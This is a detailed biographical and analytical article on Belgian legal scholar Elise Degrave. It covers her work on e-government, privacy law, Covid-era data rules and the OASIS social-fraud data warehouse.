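# Elise Degrave: Belgian legal scholar of digital government and fundamental rights

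## Training, university posts and public roles

Elise Degrave is a Belgian legal scholar who studies e-government and its effects on fundamental rights. She is a full-time professor at the Faculty of Law of the University of Namur, in French-speaking Belgium, where she heads a research team on e-government and co-directs the E-government Chair. According to her university profile, she currently researches the state's use of personal data, the digital divide, the automation of citizens' rights and the control of public-sector algorithms. She has also argued for a right not to use the internet, including in a 2024 book.

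E-government is the use of digital tools by public authorities to hold data, take decisions and deal with citizens. Some definitions are narrower, such as the one in the University of Namur's *Défense de thèse en sciences informatiques*, a 2019 notice about a computer science thesis, which ties the word to better delivery of services and information. That mostly describes the front office, where citizens contact the administration through a counter, a telephone line or a website. The back office consists of the databases, data exchanges and algorithms inside the administration, which citizens do not see. Someone who claims a benefit on a website is using the front office. If the agency then checks the claim against another agency's database, it does so in the back office. Degrave's doctoral work dealt mainly with the back office, and the front office became more prominent in her later writing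 on the internet.

Her team, the e-government unit, belongs to CRIDS, the university's research centre on information, law and society. CRIDS is part of the Namur Digital Institute (NADI), which has six research centres and about 150 researchers working on subjects from software testing to legal reasoning. The University of Namur's *L'action publique à l'ère du numérique* (2024), the programme of a conference Degrave led in March 2024, lists other CRIDS units for privacy and data protection, media law, technology and ethics, and digital media.

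The centre is old for its field. Degrave, De Terwangne and colleagues recount its history in *Yves Poullet, un homme à multiples facettes* (2018), a tribute to its founder, the jurist Yves Poullet. Namur's law, economics and computing faculties set up the original centre, CRID, which made its first public appearance in September 1979 with a conference on data banks, businesses and privacy. Poullet directed it until he became rector in 2010. Shortly before that, CRID merged with two groups working on technology assessment and on communication, which brought lawyers together with sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers. The tribute is affectionate and not a critical history, but the events it describes explain why a doctoral student in public law could find specialists in databases and privacy at Namur in 2007.

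The University of Namur created the E-government Chair in 2013, with its own funds, to offer independent expertise on digital governance, mainly to the public sector. The Chair does consultancy, training and research, and a support committee of senior managers keeps it informed of what public services need. The university lists managers from the Walloon public service and from the Crossroads Bank for Social Security, which routes data between Belgian social security bodies. Degrave has publicly criticised some of these institutions. Close contact with the people who run the systems is useful, but also a little awkward for a body that promises independence. Being funded by the university rather than by the administrations presumably helps the Chair stay independent.

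### Education and academic career

Only part of Degrave's legal education took place at Namur. She completed the first cycle of the law degree there in 2001, when the university still bore the name Facultés universitaires Notre-Dame de la Paix (FUNDP). Belgians called this cycle the "candidature", which the English version of her profile mistranslates as "Law application". She then moved to the Université catholique de Louvain (UCL), where she took her law degree in 2004 with the highest distinction and won the Prix Falys for the best dissertation in legal sciences. In 2005 she obtained the certificate of aptitude for the profession of advocate. (The profile's list of prizes also has a "Poussin d'or" and a "Poullet d'or", won "on several occasions" and followed by a winking face. The second looks like a pun on her supervisor's name.)

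She returned to Namur for her doctorate. According to the University of Namur's research portal, the doctoral project ran from 15 October 2007 to 17 May 2013, and the doctorate was awarded on 15 July 2013. Poullet and D. De Roy supervised her thesis on e-government and the protection of privacy. E. Montero Redondo chaired the jury, which also included C. de Terwangne, J.-J. Lavenue and P. Trudel. The legal publisher Larcier published the thesis as a book.

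Her later titles have to be taken from bylines and programmes, which show the post she held at a given time but not when she was appointed. In October 2016 the Belgian Senate described her only as a doctor of law at Namur specialising in e-government and privacy, although she was already teaching in the law faculty. A 2019 article for a human rights magazine, Degrave (2019), in *Numérique et démocratie*, gives her title as "chargée de cours", an academic rank roughly equivalent to lecturer. In March 2024 the conference programme listed her as "professeure" and director of the e-government unit. She was therefore promoted between 2019 and March 2024.

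### Teaching and supervision

According to the university's course list for 2026-2027, Degrave teaches *Sources et principes du droit* (sources and principles of law) to first-year bachelor students, a course Poullet also used to teach, and *Régulation et innovations technologiques*, on the regulation of new technology, to third-year students. At master's level she teaches *Gouvernance d'Internet et E-Gouvernement*, which is part of the specialised master in internet law, according to her profile. She also teaches another introductory course, *Sources, principes et méthodes du droit I*, which has a code from outside the law degree. If the numbering follows the law faculty's pattern, this course is for second-year bachelor students.

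Degrave has taught these four courses every year since 2023-2024. She was already teaching two of the subjects in 2016, when the moderator at the Senate introduced her as the teacher of sources and principles of law and of internet governance and e-government. The only addition for 2026-2027 is a dissertation with an internship. It has the same new code prefix as the master's course on internet governance, which suggests that the university has reorganised that master's programme. Degrave also sits on Namur's Teaching Council and on the support committee of PUNCH, the university's scheme for changing how its teachers teach.

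The University of Namur lists Degrave as supervisor of *Law-making in a democratic state in the age of artificial intelligence*, a research project led by Aline Nardi and scheduled to run from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2026. The university's portal classes it as a research project, not a doctorate, though the university's *NaDI doctoral students are launching “What If AI…,” a lecture series* describes Nardi as a doctoral student at CRIDS. From March to June 2025, Degrave and another colleague, Florian Jacques, ran a training project on the law governing exchanges of information between public authorities.

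Nardi and Jacques both spoke at the March 2024 conference. Its four sessions dealt with making law in a digital age, getting public information out of an opaque administration, deciding with algorithms, and digitising without discriminating. Degrave shared the session on public information with Philippe Laloux, a journalist at the Brussels daily *Le Soir*. The two then wrote a chapter on combining research with investigative journalism for a 2025 book in the CRIDS series. It is unusual for a professor of public law to work with a reporter, but it makes more sense when administrations do not readily disclose what she studies.

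### Public roles, current and past

According to her profile, Degrave wants to develop digital law "in action", and much of her work outside the university involves explaining to public bodies what the law requires of them. She trains administrative staff and future senior managers in data governance and data protection. Parliaments and the legislation section of the Council of State, which gives legal opinions on draft Belgian laws, occasionally invite her as an expert. In March 2021, for instance, a committee of the Chamber of Representatives heard her on a draft pandemic law.

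She is also on the editorial boards of a European review of digital administration and law and of Justice-en-ligne, a website about the justice system, and she is a member of the Institute for Justice Studies.

The profile still lists her seat on the Walloon Digital Council as current, but Wallonia has since rearranged the institutions around it. In *Digital Council*, a page on a European platform for digital skills, Silina describes the Council as an independent body of six experts set up in 2015. The Council checked whether the measures taken by the regional government and its digital agency, the Agence du Numérique, fitted the region's digital strategy, and sent its recommendations to the government through the digital minister. From 2016 it met quarterly, according to Digital Wallonia, the platform for that strategy.

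On 12 June 2025 the Walloon government approved, at first reading, a plan to abolish the Council and transfer its tasks to the agency. The Gouvernement wallon's press release *Numérique* (2025) justifies the plan by the need for a more readable and coherent policy in a sector it calls fragmented. The Parlement wallon's *Décret portant organisation de l'Agence du Numérique* (2026), in force since 29 March 2026, makes the agency the single reference body for the region's digital policy and gives it the task of issuing non-binding opinions and recommendations. The decree does not mention the Council by name, and no end date for Degrave's membership has been published. Her seat is still best treated as a past role, although the profile lists it as current, because the government decided to close the Council and the agency now has the advisory task.

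The Council stood outside the agency whose measures it reviewed, whereas the agency will now advise on a policy that it also steers. Under the decree, the government appoints the agency's board and can end a director's term early. The board must include three outside directors chosen for their professional experience in information technology and related fields. A jurist could be among the other directors, but the decree reserves no seat for expertise in fundamental rights. Having one body in charge may well be more efficient, as the government argues, but it leaves less room for the kind of outside adviser Degrave was.

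Degrave has also been involved in campaigning. Her byline on a 2019 article in the magazine of the Ligue des droits de l'homme, a Belgian human rights league, identifies her as a member of the League's commission on new technologies and privacy. The article appeared in an issue built around a memorandum of demands. In it, Degrave complained that the legislator had abolished the sectoral committees, which used to authorise and publish transfers of data held by the state, and replaced them with protocols written by the authorities concerned. She wanted politicians to take basic digital training from providers other than companies with products to sell. She also warned that rights of access and erasure would be meaningless unless people used them. Her current profile does not list the League among her outside responsibilities, so her membership can be confirmed only for 2019.

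### The Senate talk of October 2016

The fullest early example of Degrave addressing lawmakers is her talk on 17 October 2016 at a Senate colloquium on privacy and new technologies. The Sénat de Belgique's proceedings, *La vie privée des citoyens et la protection des données* (2016), print it in full. She had 15 minutes, and she asked how citizens could keep some control over an administration whose tools they find hard to understand.

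She began by describing how the back office had changed. Ministries used to work separately, each collecting its own information from citizens. Belgium then linked administrations with related tasks into networks, each built around a crossroads bank. One institution records each piece of data and is responsible for its accuracy. When another institution needs it, the crossroads bank fetches it from the first and passes it on. The bank does not store everyone's data itself, because a central store would be too dangerous if someone hacked it. In principle, citizens supply each piece of information only once.

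Several laws go further and oblige administrations to check the network before asking the citizen. Degrave illustrated this obligation with a case from the Brussels labour court. A man had applied to a public welfare centre for a minimum income, and the centre refused because he could not produce an old document about family allowances. The judge found that the document was available in the social security network and that the centre should have fetched it, so the centre had to pay.

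But citizens can only rely on such a rule if they know that the network holds their data. To see what the social security network had on file, they had to fill in a form by hand, photocopy their identity card, post both and wait for a written answer. Degrave repeated a quip current at the time, that the administration travelled by limousine while the citizen went on foot.

She made an exception for the National Register, the state's basic file on residents, where people could log in with their electronic identity card and see which institutions had consulted their data. While working on her thesis she tried this and found that an official in her municipality had looked at her photograph at nine o'clock one evening. She asked why. The municipality passed the question to the police, who passed it to the civil registry, and nobody could tell her. She told the story as a joke against herself,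 and one unexplained consultation does not prove abuse, but it does show that the log is of limited use if officials don't have to explain why they consulted the data. The log had once also shown the individual official's number, until the Belgian privacy commission decided that this infringed the official's privacy.

Her remedy was a single portal covering every administration, where citizens could see which databases held information on them, where it had gone and who had consulted it. Such a portal can leave the data where they are, so it does not recreate the central store she had warned about. But anyone who got hold of a citizen's card and PIN would see the full overview at once, a risk she did not address. The proposal needs strong login protection, and perhaps limits on what the portal displays.

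Her second request to the legislator was for a legal text settling whether commercial use of the electronic identity card was allowed at all. Retailers had begun to use it as a loyalty card, and a company called Freedelity was copying the data on the chip, along with a record of purchases, into a database covering several million consumers. The privacy commission allowed this if customers gave free and informed consent. Degrave doubted that the consent was free or informed, since customers typically got a ten-euro voucher for agreeing and nobody told them what would happen to their data.

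Paul De Hert, a privacy scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel who opened the colloquium, had said that jurists had no cause for pessimism because the constitution protected privacy and Belgium had an independent commission that helped citizens free of charge. Degrave could have accepted all of that. Her complaint was that even a very patient citizen could not get anyone to honour rights that the law already granted. She told the senators that the incident with the photograph had made her decide to look into it further.

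## The doctoral thesis on e-government and privacy, and its test during Covid-19

Degrave defended her thesis, *L'e-gouvernement et la protection de la vie privée. Légalité, transparence et contrôle*, on 17 May 2013, and the 2014 book version has more than 700 pages. In it, she asked how citizens can keep some control over the administration, a question she later put to the senators.

She covered the same ground in several shorter pieces, most fully in *La protection de la vie privée dans l'e-gouvernement* (2015). Degrave sees two equally serious dangers in the government's use of computers. The one people usually worry about is Big Brother, a state that knows everything about everyone. The other, which she associates with Kafka and thinks people overlook, is an administration so technical and remote that nobody outside can understand it, or therefore control it. She also complained that,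 among the lawyers who could help, specialists in administrative law neglected technology as if they were afraid of computers, while data protection specialists got lost in administrative law. Her thesis tried to bring the two fields together under three headings: legality, transparency and control.

### One change of address

In the networks that Degrave described to the Senate, a single database, officially called an "authentic source", holds a given fact, and hubs pass the data on. The first hub, the Crossroads Bank for Social Security, dates from the early 1990s. The health sector got its own hub in 2008, and the federal state, Flanders and the French-speaking authorities followed in 2012 and 2013.

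When records were kept on paper, a woman who moved house might have had to report her new address fifteen times, according to Degrave (2024) in *RGPD et pouvoirs publics*. Now she tells her municipality, and the address goes into the National Register. When the pension office needs it, it asks the Crossroads Bank, which fetches it. A law of 5 May 2014 extended this principle of single collection to all federal ministries, which may not ask her again for information the network already holds.

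If the clerk types 12 instead of 21, every service that relies on the register gets the wrong house number for her, and none has a reason to check with her. Degrave calls this a domino effect. Filling in fifteen forms was a nuisance, but each form was a chance to notice a mistake. With a single source, one correction fixes all later uses, provided that no service has kept its own copy, but it does not restore a deadline she missed because the letter went to a neighbour.

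A correct address can do harm too. Degrave mentions people whose former partners found their new address through the National Register and harassed them.

In 2006, the labour court in Liège considered who should pay when an office fails to use correct information available through the network. A pensioner had reported his wife's death to the municipality, so the National Register recorded it and the pension office could have seen it through the Crossroads Bank. The office argued that he should have told it as well, and claimed back five years of overpaid pension instead of the usual six months. The court rejected this argument because he did not have to do what an institution was already legally bound to do. The case concerned a missed update, but the same reasoning should protect someone who reported her address correctly and whose municipality entered it wrongly.

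Degrave doesn't want to go back to paper, and she thinks the Belgian design is good. *Privacy by design et e-gouvernement* (Degrave and Vanderose, 2013) compared it with a single central database like the one France planned in the 1970s, called SAFARI. The Belgian design avoids the danger of a central store and lets the Crossroads Bank check whether an administration has permission before passing on any data. Degrave found that supervisors in the Netherlands, which has thirteen basic registers, checked the legality of access only afterwards.

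Degrave and Vanderose probably claimed too much when they wrote that citizens have a different identification number in each network, which prevents cross-referencing. Degrave herself describes a committee whose job included authorising other bodies to use the National Register number, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Their article also mentions data warehouses for detecting fraud, which combine much of the data that the design keeps separate.

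### Legality

Article 22 of the Constitution, in force since 1994, protects private life except in the cases and under the conditions that a law lays down. In *Droit belge* (2013), Degrave concludes from this that processing personal data is in principle forbidden unless a law provides for it. "Law" here means an act of an elected assembly, so a ministerial decree is not enough. The European Convention on Human Rights also accepts other kinds of legal rule.

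There are two reasons for involving parliament. Citizens should be able to read in advance what the state may do with their data, and somebody other than the administration should weigh efficiency against privacy, because an administration tends to give its own efficiency too much weight.

A vague law does not satisfy Article 22 either. Parliament itself must define what the courts call the essential elements: which data the state will use, for what purpose, who may consult or receive them, and how long the state may keep them. Degrave pays particular attention to purpose, because harmless data can be put to an unwelcome use. Her example is a municipal official who looks up residents' dates of birth and writes to them on their seventieth birthday to ask whether they would like to reserve a grave.

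The opinions of the Privacy Commission, then the supervisory authority, show how precise the purpose has to be. A rule could not give an administration access to the National Register simply "for the performance of its tasks in the public interest". Nor could an administration record data about cars merely to "know the mileage", since that was a means of protecting buyers against mileage fraud, and the rule had to state that purpose.

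Proportionality then limits the data themselves. The Flemish social housing company, for example, asked for the taxable income of people seeking a social loan. Because it didn't need the exact figure, the competent committee recommended a system that would show it only whether each applicant met the income condition.

Degrave found that Belgian law fell short of these standards. The rules were scattered and full of jargon. Parliament had passed some of them inside catch-all programme laws without any real debate, which met the formal requirement but defeated its purpose.

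Degrave accepts that the constraints of e-government rule out too strict a reading of Article 22. Her approach has parliament make the essential choices and leaves technical execution to others. But whether a choice is essential or merely technical is often open to argument, and the Covid cases depended on that question.

Degrave also objected to how the Constitutional Court applied privacy law to Belgium's federal system. The Court lets the regions and communities regulate data processing in their own fields, but it treated the federal privacy act of 1992 as a minimum they had to respect. Degrave pointed out that federal laws and regional decrees have equal rank in Belgium, so this subordination had no legal basis. She suggested writing the requirement into the special law that divides powers, as Belgium had already done for public procurement. The point is somewhat less urgent now that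 the GDPR binds all these legislatures directly.

### Transparency

In 2003 the French Community, which then collected the television licence fee in French-speaking Belgium, sent a demand for payment to a man known as J.-M. D. He suspected that the demand was based on wrong data and asked to see the data. He got no reply, so he went to court. The first judge overlooked his request. In 2009 the court of appeal in Liège rejected it because his lawyer had since received a copy of the declaration that the French Community had filed with the Privacy Commission.

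The Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest ordinary court, quashed that ruling in early 2013. (Degrave's note on the case, *Transparence administrative et traitements de données à caractère personnel* (2013), dates the judgment 14 January in its heading but 14 February in its text.) A declaration to the supervisor describes categories of data in the abstract, so J.-M. D. could not learn from it what the administration had recorded about him. The right of access entitled him to his own data, and to know where they came from and who had received them. Degrave adds that the answer has to be intelligible, so a list of untranslated codes is not enough.

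He was clearly right, but it took him almost ten years to prove it. Even then, the judgment only set aside the refusal and did not give him the data.

Officials told Degrave that in 2012 the finance ministry, the Walloon public service and the social insurance institute for the self-employed had not yet received a single request under the access provision. A right used so rarely does little to check the administration. Degrave blames ignorance of the right and the work involved. Besides doing the paperwork, citizens had to guess which bodies held their data, and their requests could be refused under any of many exceptions. Her explanation is plausible, but most people may also not have been curious.

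Degrave also recognised that a complete and readable answer can take an official a lot of work. This was one reason she favoured the online portal that she later proposed to the Senate.

### Control

If citizens rarely check, the supervisor matters more. For most of this period the supervisor was the Privacy Commission, which began in 1983 as the body overseeing the National Register. In *La Commission de la protection de la vie privée* (2013), Degrave describes it as having many tasks but little enforcement power. It advised on draft laws, mediated complaints and could inspect premises, while its sectoral committees authorised data transfers. It could also refer offences to prosecutors, as it did in April 2013 after the national railway company accidentally put the details of nearly a million passengers online.

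But the Commission could not impose a fine, issue a public warning or order anyone to stop. According to Degrave, it was the only data protection authority in the European Union without the power to give such orders, although a 1995 directive required authorities to have it. The Commission could go to court on behalf of citizens in general, but it had never done so.

She also worried about the Commission's independence. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled against Germany in 2010 and Austria in 2012, holding that a data protection authority must be free from direct or indirect outside influence. It also warned of "anticipatory obedience", where members comply with political wishes before anyone orders them to. In Belgium the House of Representatives elected the Commission's members from a government list of two candidates for each seat. The Council of State, as adviser on draft laws, had called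 this arrangement unusual.

Degrave thought it reasonable to assume that ministers would choose people from their own offices and administrations. She does not say how many members came from there, so this part of her case is a suspicion. Her structural objection is stronger, because the law did not stop an official of a supervised administration from sitting on the Commission and even required a specialist in public-sector data management. Half the members of most sectoral committees also came from the Commission, so an official could supervise his or her own employer on more than one body.

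There was a case for having such people, because they knew the systems. The Commission itself defended the sectoral committees as places where practitioners could find concrete solutions to concrete problems. Degrave wanted to keep that expertise. She proposed public hearings of candidates, election by a special majority, and a ban on directors of administrations becoming members. Another option was a single commissioner supported by advisers, as in Germany or Canada. She also gave Belgium credit for moving the Commission from the justice ministry to the House in 2003.

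That move made it unclear whether the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, could review the Commission's decisions. The Council reviews decisions of administrative authorities, and a body outside government control did not quite fit the definition. Degrave argued that the Council should treat the Commission as an administrative authority by analogy, because an unlawful decision does the same damage whoever makes it. She wanted the Commission to be independent but still subject to judicial review.

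### After the GDPR

The GDPR and the Belgian reforms around it met several of Degrave's demands. A new Data Protection Authority replaced the Commission, with a litigation chamber that can impose fines. In one case, a parking company and a bailiff were pursuing a driver over an unpaid charge. The chamber found that someone had looked up her details in the vehicle register the day after the offence, before her time to pay voluntarily had run out. It also objected to the bailiff's contact form, which gave the impression that every field was mandatory. It fined the bailiff, but an appeal court cancelled the fine in 2021, ruling that a reprimand would have been enough. Degrave calls that reasoning very debatable.

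Her 2024 chapter shows practising lawyers how to raise data protection arguments against public authorities. Years earlier, she had noticed that they seldom did so, or did so badly. Lawyers can challenge a law because it leaves out the essential elements, or a decision because the authority used inaccurate or excessive data. They can also object that the authority demanded documents it should have fetched from the network. An authority cannot normally avoid these rules by pointing to the citizen's consent, because people who depend on the state for benefits aren't free to refuse.

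For example, the finance ministry once required people to open a Microsoft account to view tax information online, even though the information was public. The Data Protection Authority objected in 2019, and the ministry dropped the requirement.

Some of this is less new than the phrase "new arguments" in her subtitle suggests. The pension case dates from 2006, and the welfare case she described to the Senate dates from 2010. Both rest on Belgian rules about the Crossroads Bank that long predate the GDPR. The GDPR adds a common set of requirements, which the courts can read together with Article 22 to decide what a Belgian law must contain.

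### The pandemic

Covid-19 tested the principle of legality. Bourgaux (2021) told the House in a written opinion that, by early 2021, Belgium had been fighting the epidemic for a year through 36 ministerial decrees. The government then presented a draft pandemic law that would let ministers declare an epidemic emergency for up to three months at a time. The declaration would take effect immediately, and parliament would confirm it afterwards. The House committee on the interior heard Degrave as an expert on the draft on 10 March 2021. The resulting law dates from 14 August 2021.

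There are serious arguments for acting first and debating later. An epidemic can change faster than parliament can legislate, and in March 2020 Belgium did not have a government with full powers. It also seems sensible to let specialists decide which laboratory or call centre needs which data, instead of passing a new law for every transfer. The Constitutional Court allows parliament to delegate technical matters, provided parliament has defined the subject and both parliament and the courts can check the result.

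But this argument is weaker for a database than for a curfew, because a decision to store data for decades hardly has to be taken overnight. Degrave points out that the rules allowed the state to keep vaccination data for thirty years after the vaccination. She asks whether that was proportionate, which authorities would have access and what they would use the data for. She thinks parliament should have debated these questions properly, partly because an explanation might have won public trust for the vaccination campaign.

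Parliament could also move quickly when it had to. In late April 2020 the Data Protection Authority was examining a draft royal decree to set up a Covid database at Sciensano, the public health institute. By 25 May it was examining a bill for such a database, and the next day a House committee held a hearing, which Merckx (2020) records in *Proposition de loi portant création d'une banque de données auprès de Sciensano*. This shows that an emergency left some room for debate, though not that the debate was good enough.

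Degrave notes that contact tracing could affect freedom of religion as well as privacy, because the data could reveal that someone had attended a particular place of worship. She also commented on quarantine checks in an April 2021 *Le Soir* article with a headline describing the rules as a "legislative UFO". The phrase may well be the newspaper's, but it fits her broader complaint about data rules with no clear place in the legal order.

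Her main criticism was of the Information Security Committee, which parliament had created in 2018 to authorise transfers of social security and health data, much as the old sectoral committees had done. The Committee was supposed to check technical points, such as whether data were properly anonymous. Degrave argues that the law was so vague that, in practice, the Committee could decide who received which data and why, which is parliament's job. For instance, the agreement on vaccination data let it authorise transfers to persons and bodies "charged with a task in the public interest", which could cover a great many recipients.

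The Council of State had criticised the Committee's powers in April 2018, before the Committee existed, and did so again over contact tracing and vaccination. The Constitutional Court agreed in September 2022 and June 2023. It found that the Committee took binding decisions, that the law did not limit its discretion, and that parliament had no control over its decisions. Nothing in EU law justified this. The government therefore lost on the point Degrave had pressed hardest, but the Court did not forbid delegation altogether, so a committee with a narrower task could still be constitutional.

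Parliament amended the law in November 2023. The new text describes the Committee's decisions as limited and technical, and confirms that people can challenge them before the Council of State. On 12 June 2024 the Council annulled a Committee decision for the first time. That decision had allowed the National Social Security Office to receive health data. This is the kind of judicial review Degrave had wanted for the old Privacy Commission. She remains sceptical about the rest of the reform. The Committee's decisions are still binding, and many of the laws it is meant to apply are as vague as before, because their drafters had counted on the Committee to fill the gaps. She wonders whether the amendment is only cosmetic, which seems a fair worry because describing the decisions as technical does not ensure that they are.

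Journalists also played a part. The University of Namur lists an interview on state profiling that Philippe Laloux of *Le Soir* conducted with Degrave in March 2021. In May he published an article on the Committee, which she later cited as part of the outcry that pushed parliament to act. In their 2025 chapter, they call this kind of alliance a major democratic issue.

An alliance between legal scholars and journalists can be useful in cases like the Committee's. It had taken 734 decisions since 2018, and Degrave found no way to search them by keyword. A lawyer can recognise a decision that lacks a proper legal basis, but a newspaper is much better placed to make people care about it. However, if a reporter quotes a scholar who then cites the reporter, readers may mistake one source for two. In this case the central objection also had an independent source, because the Council of State had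 raised it three years before Laloux's article appeared.

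## Secret algorithms in the Belgian administration

In April 2015 the Belgian government approved a plan of 85 measures against social fraud. One would use jobseekers' water, gas and electricity consumption to check whether they lived where they said they did. Someone who lives alone gets a higher unemployment benefit than someone who lives with a partner, so some people register at an address they don't use or leave a partner off the form. Very low consumption could suggest an empty flat, and very high consumption an undeclared partner.

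Degrave criticised the plan two months later in *Contrôle des assurés sociaux et profilage dans le secteur public* (2015). She doubted that anyone could define normal consumption, especially for poor households, because dilapidated, badly insulated buildings push their bills up while lack of money makes them economise. The Privacy Commission had expressed similar doubts in 2012 about an earlier version of the idea. Degrave also asked whether suppliers would hand over every customer's readings, when it would be enough to report whether each customer had crossed the threshold.

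A law of May 2016 partly addressed Degrave's concerns. Degrave (2020) explains in *The Use of Secret Algorithms to Combat Social Fraud in Belgium* that suppliers send data only on customers whose consumption is at least 80% above or below the average for their registered household. A person registered alone is therefore reported only if they use at most a fifth of the average or at least 1.8 times the average. That should spare most people who are just saving on heating. It may also miss many undeclared partners, since two people sharing a flat rarely use twice as much as one. The administration identifies benefit claimants only after receiving the data, so it still gets data on customers with unusual consumption who claim no benefits.

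### How OASIS works

OASIS is a data warehouse, a large database that combines records from many sources so software can search them for signs of social fraud. In 2015 Degrave expected the state to run the energy data through OASIS, and in a 2020 article she reported that it had.

Sources disagree about when OASIS began. An undated description published by the European Labour Authority, in the European Platform Undeclared Work's *Factsheets on Existing Tools to Address Undeclared Work*, gives 2001. Degrave's 2020 article gives 2005 in one place and 2004 in another. The footnotes to her 2015 article largely resolve the disagreement. They cite a March 2001 decision on a ministry's request to create OASIS for construction and a few other trades, and they date the working system to 2005, citing a parliamentary report. The project therefore dates from 2001, and 2004 is probably a mistake.

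The factsheet lists nine sources of data, including employers' declarations of wages and hours, the start and end dates of jobs, the register of building sites and subcontractors, unemployment records and VAT returns. The software searches these data for warning signs, such as a firm whose turnover rises while its staff shrinks. It then ranks firms by their risk of fraud so that inspectors can decide where to go first.

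Degrave gives an example of two alarms working together. A company hires many workers and declares them all, but never pays their social security contributions. By the time the National Social Security Office (NSSO) notices, the workers have moved to another company, which does the same. One alarm detects the mass arrival of workers, and the other detects the debts that then start to build up.

She also illustrates profiling with an imaginary university researcher whose car and house look too expensive for the salary. The researcher was Odile, with an Audi TT, in 2015 and had become John, with a Ferrari, by 2020. Degrave warns that the example is oversimplified. It may also mislead, because the warning signs in the factsheet all concern firms, not private lifestyles.

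Simonofski, Tombal and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 people working on tax and social fraud in the federal administration for *Balancing fraud analytics with legal requirements*, the best source on what happens after an alarm. The warehouse holds codes instead of names. Some staff code the data and suggest warning signs, and others search for suspicious cases. When they find one, they carry out a risk analysis and uncover the identity behind the code. An inspector then investigates, and only this inspection can establish fraud.

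If the inspector finds nothing, nobody tells the person or firm about the flag. An innocent firm could therefore be flagged repeatedly without knowing why. Simonofski and colleagues expect inspectors' feedback to eliminate false signals quickly, but did not measure whether it does.

It is less clear how much OASIS is used on benefit claimants. According to the same study, social security bodies mostly check claimants by comparing databases, for example to see whether someone on unemployment benefit also has a salary. Some of these checks run automatically before payment. OASIS's data mining mainly targets employers, health institutions and the self-employed. Degrave's own texts differ on whom it targets. Her 2020 article covers both employers and claimants, while one of her 2023 pieces mentions employers and another mentions claimants. OASIS evidently began with employers. The 2016 law extended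 similar methods to claimants, though not necessarily through OASIS.

### Degrave's argument, and the replies to it

Her argument starts from the fact that citizens cannot opt out of the state. Degrave, Maertens and Roy (2023), in *Les droits fondamentaux face aux algorithmes du secteur public*, point out that people can refuse to open an Instagram account but still have to enrol their children in school. The state can still legitimately check what people tell it, and honest employers, who must pay contributions themselves, have good reason to want it to catch those who don't. But since the state can't rely on citizens' consent, the law has to set the limits.

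Degrave thinks the law does not provide them. In 2015 she called OASIS unconstitutional because no legal text governed it, contrary to the principle of legality she had set out in her thesis. Parliament did not act until September 2018, in the law that also created the Information Security Committee. One provision lets social security institutions and inspectors combine "all data necessary" for enforcing labour and social security law in a data warehouse and use them for profiling. It does not mention OASIS. While the text was still a draft, the Data Protection Authority objected that privacy law did not permit such a "blank cheque", and the Council of State wanted parliament to define the essential elements. The final text added short definitions of data matching and data mining, but Degrave sees no real improvement.

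Degrave and colleagues still wrote in 2023 that OASIS had no legal framework, which was an overstatement by then. Her 2020 criticism that the framework is far too vague is more accurate and supports her argument just as well.

An institution that wants data from the warehouse needs either a decision from the Information Security Committee or a protocol that states its purpose and the data it needs, so the administration can reply that the details are settled later. These checks can block a request. Simonofski and colleagues report that one institution wanted applicants' IP addresses, to see whether they were really in Belgium, and could not get them because the request was disproportionate. But the committee is a poor substitute for a precise law. The same study found that some members held posts in the administrations that came to it for permission, and the Constitutional Court has since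 objected, in the Covid cases, to the committee's wide discretion.

Degrave also had difficulty finding out about the system. She came across the name OASIS by chance while reading the data protection authority's decisions. In 2011 she asked for official documents, and the president of the sectoral committee for social security refused because they could be a "source of misunderstanding". The federal CADA, the commission that gives opinions on access to administrative documents, told her that the access law did not apply to that committee. Officials sent her from one department to another, and she eventually relied on two who spoke in confidence.

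OASIS was not entirely secret, however. The Comité sectoriel de la Sécurité sociale et de la Santé's *Délibération n° 08/047 du 2 septembre 2008* (2008) allowed three universities to study how data mining could improve OASIS, using coded data on about 250,000 firms, and it lists those data field by field. Degrave wrote in 2020 that she had found no exhaustive list of the data in OASIS. The 2008 list doesn't contradict her, since it was for a research project. Still, anyone who found the decision could learn a good deal about the inputs, though not the exact rules that set off an alarm.

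According to Degrave, this secrecy defeats the administration's duty to give reasons for its decisions, because officials cannot explain a choice that depends on software they don't understand. OASIS does not impose penalties, but she regards its flag as a decision, since without the flag there might be no inspection and therefore no penalty. If she is right, the flag may conflict with the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions and with the constitutional rule that an authority must exercise its powers itself. She left the question open in 2020. Simonofski and colleagues also think a flag could count as an automated decision.

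This part of her case is weaker for people who are penalised, because they receive reasons based on what the inspector found and can contest them. How the inspector chose their firm doesn't change whether it owed the money. Her argument is much stronger for people whom inspectors visit repeatedly and clear each time, because they get no decision and so no reasons.

The software may also be easier to understand than the phrase "black box" suggests. In 2008 the sectoral committee described warning signs based on inspectors' expertise, with no data mining yet to validate or correct them. Officials told Simonofski and colleagues that inspectors still suggested the signs and the software just looked for them. If so, the state should find it fairly easy to explain how OASIS works and has less excuse for not doing so.

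Degrave concludes that outsiders cannot tell whether OASIS discriminates. She does not claim to have shown that it does. The Comité sectoriel de la Sécurité sociale et de la Santé allowed the researchers to receive the sex, year of birth and nationality of employers who were individuals, taken from a register of past investigations. This does not prove that any alarm used nationality, but it is a good reason to check.

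A factsheet from the European Platform Undeclared Work reports that every known case of fraud used to test OASIS raised a red flag, but a system that flagged every firm would also pass that test. The factsheet doesn't report how often OASIS flags innocent firms, or which ones, and both are needed to detect discrimination. Simonofski and colleagues, who had far better access to officials, could not rule out discrimination either, as the officials they interviewed gave them no evidence that would settle the question. Several of these researchers work at Degrave's institute, so they are not entirely independent of her.

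### What the Dutch cases show

Degrave often refers to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though she usually writes "family allowances", which are a different benefit. From 2013 the Dutch authorities used an algorithm that gave claimants a risk score and treated dual nationality or a foreign-sounding name as a sign of risk. Officials followed the scores, demanded ever more documents and made families repay money they had been entitled to. The government resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021.

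Her figures need to be read with some care. Degrave and colleagues give 25,000 to 35,000 victims and demands of up to several tens of thousands of euros. Degrave (2025), in *Ce que le numérique fait à l'Etat et à nos droits*, gives 26,000 parents, 11,000 of them from ethnic minorities, and demands of up to 10,000 euros. The maximum demands conflict, though the numbers of people are compatible. She also writes that 1,675 children were taken from their families and that 555 had not returned by the end of 2022. Her source is a speech in the European Parliament on 5 October 2022, so it can't show how many were still away at the end of the year. The total also doesn't show how many of the children would have gone into care anyway.

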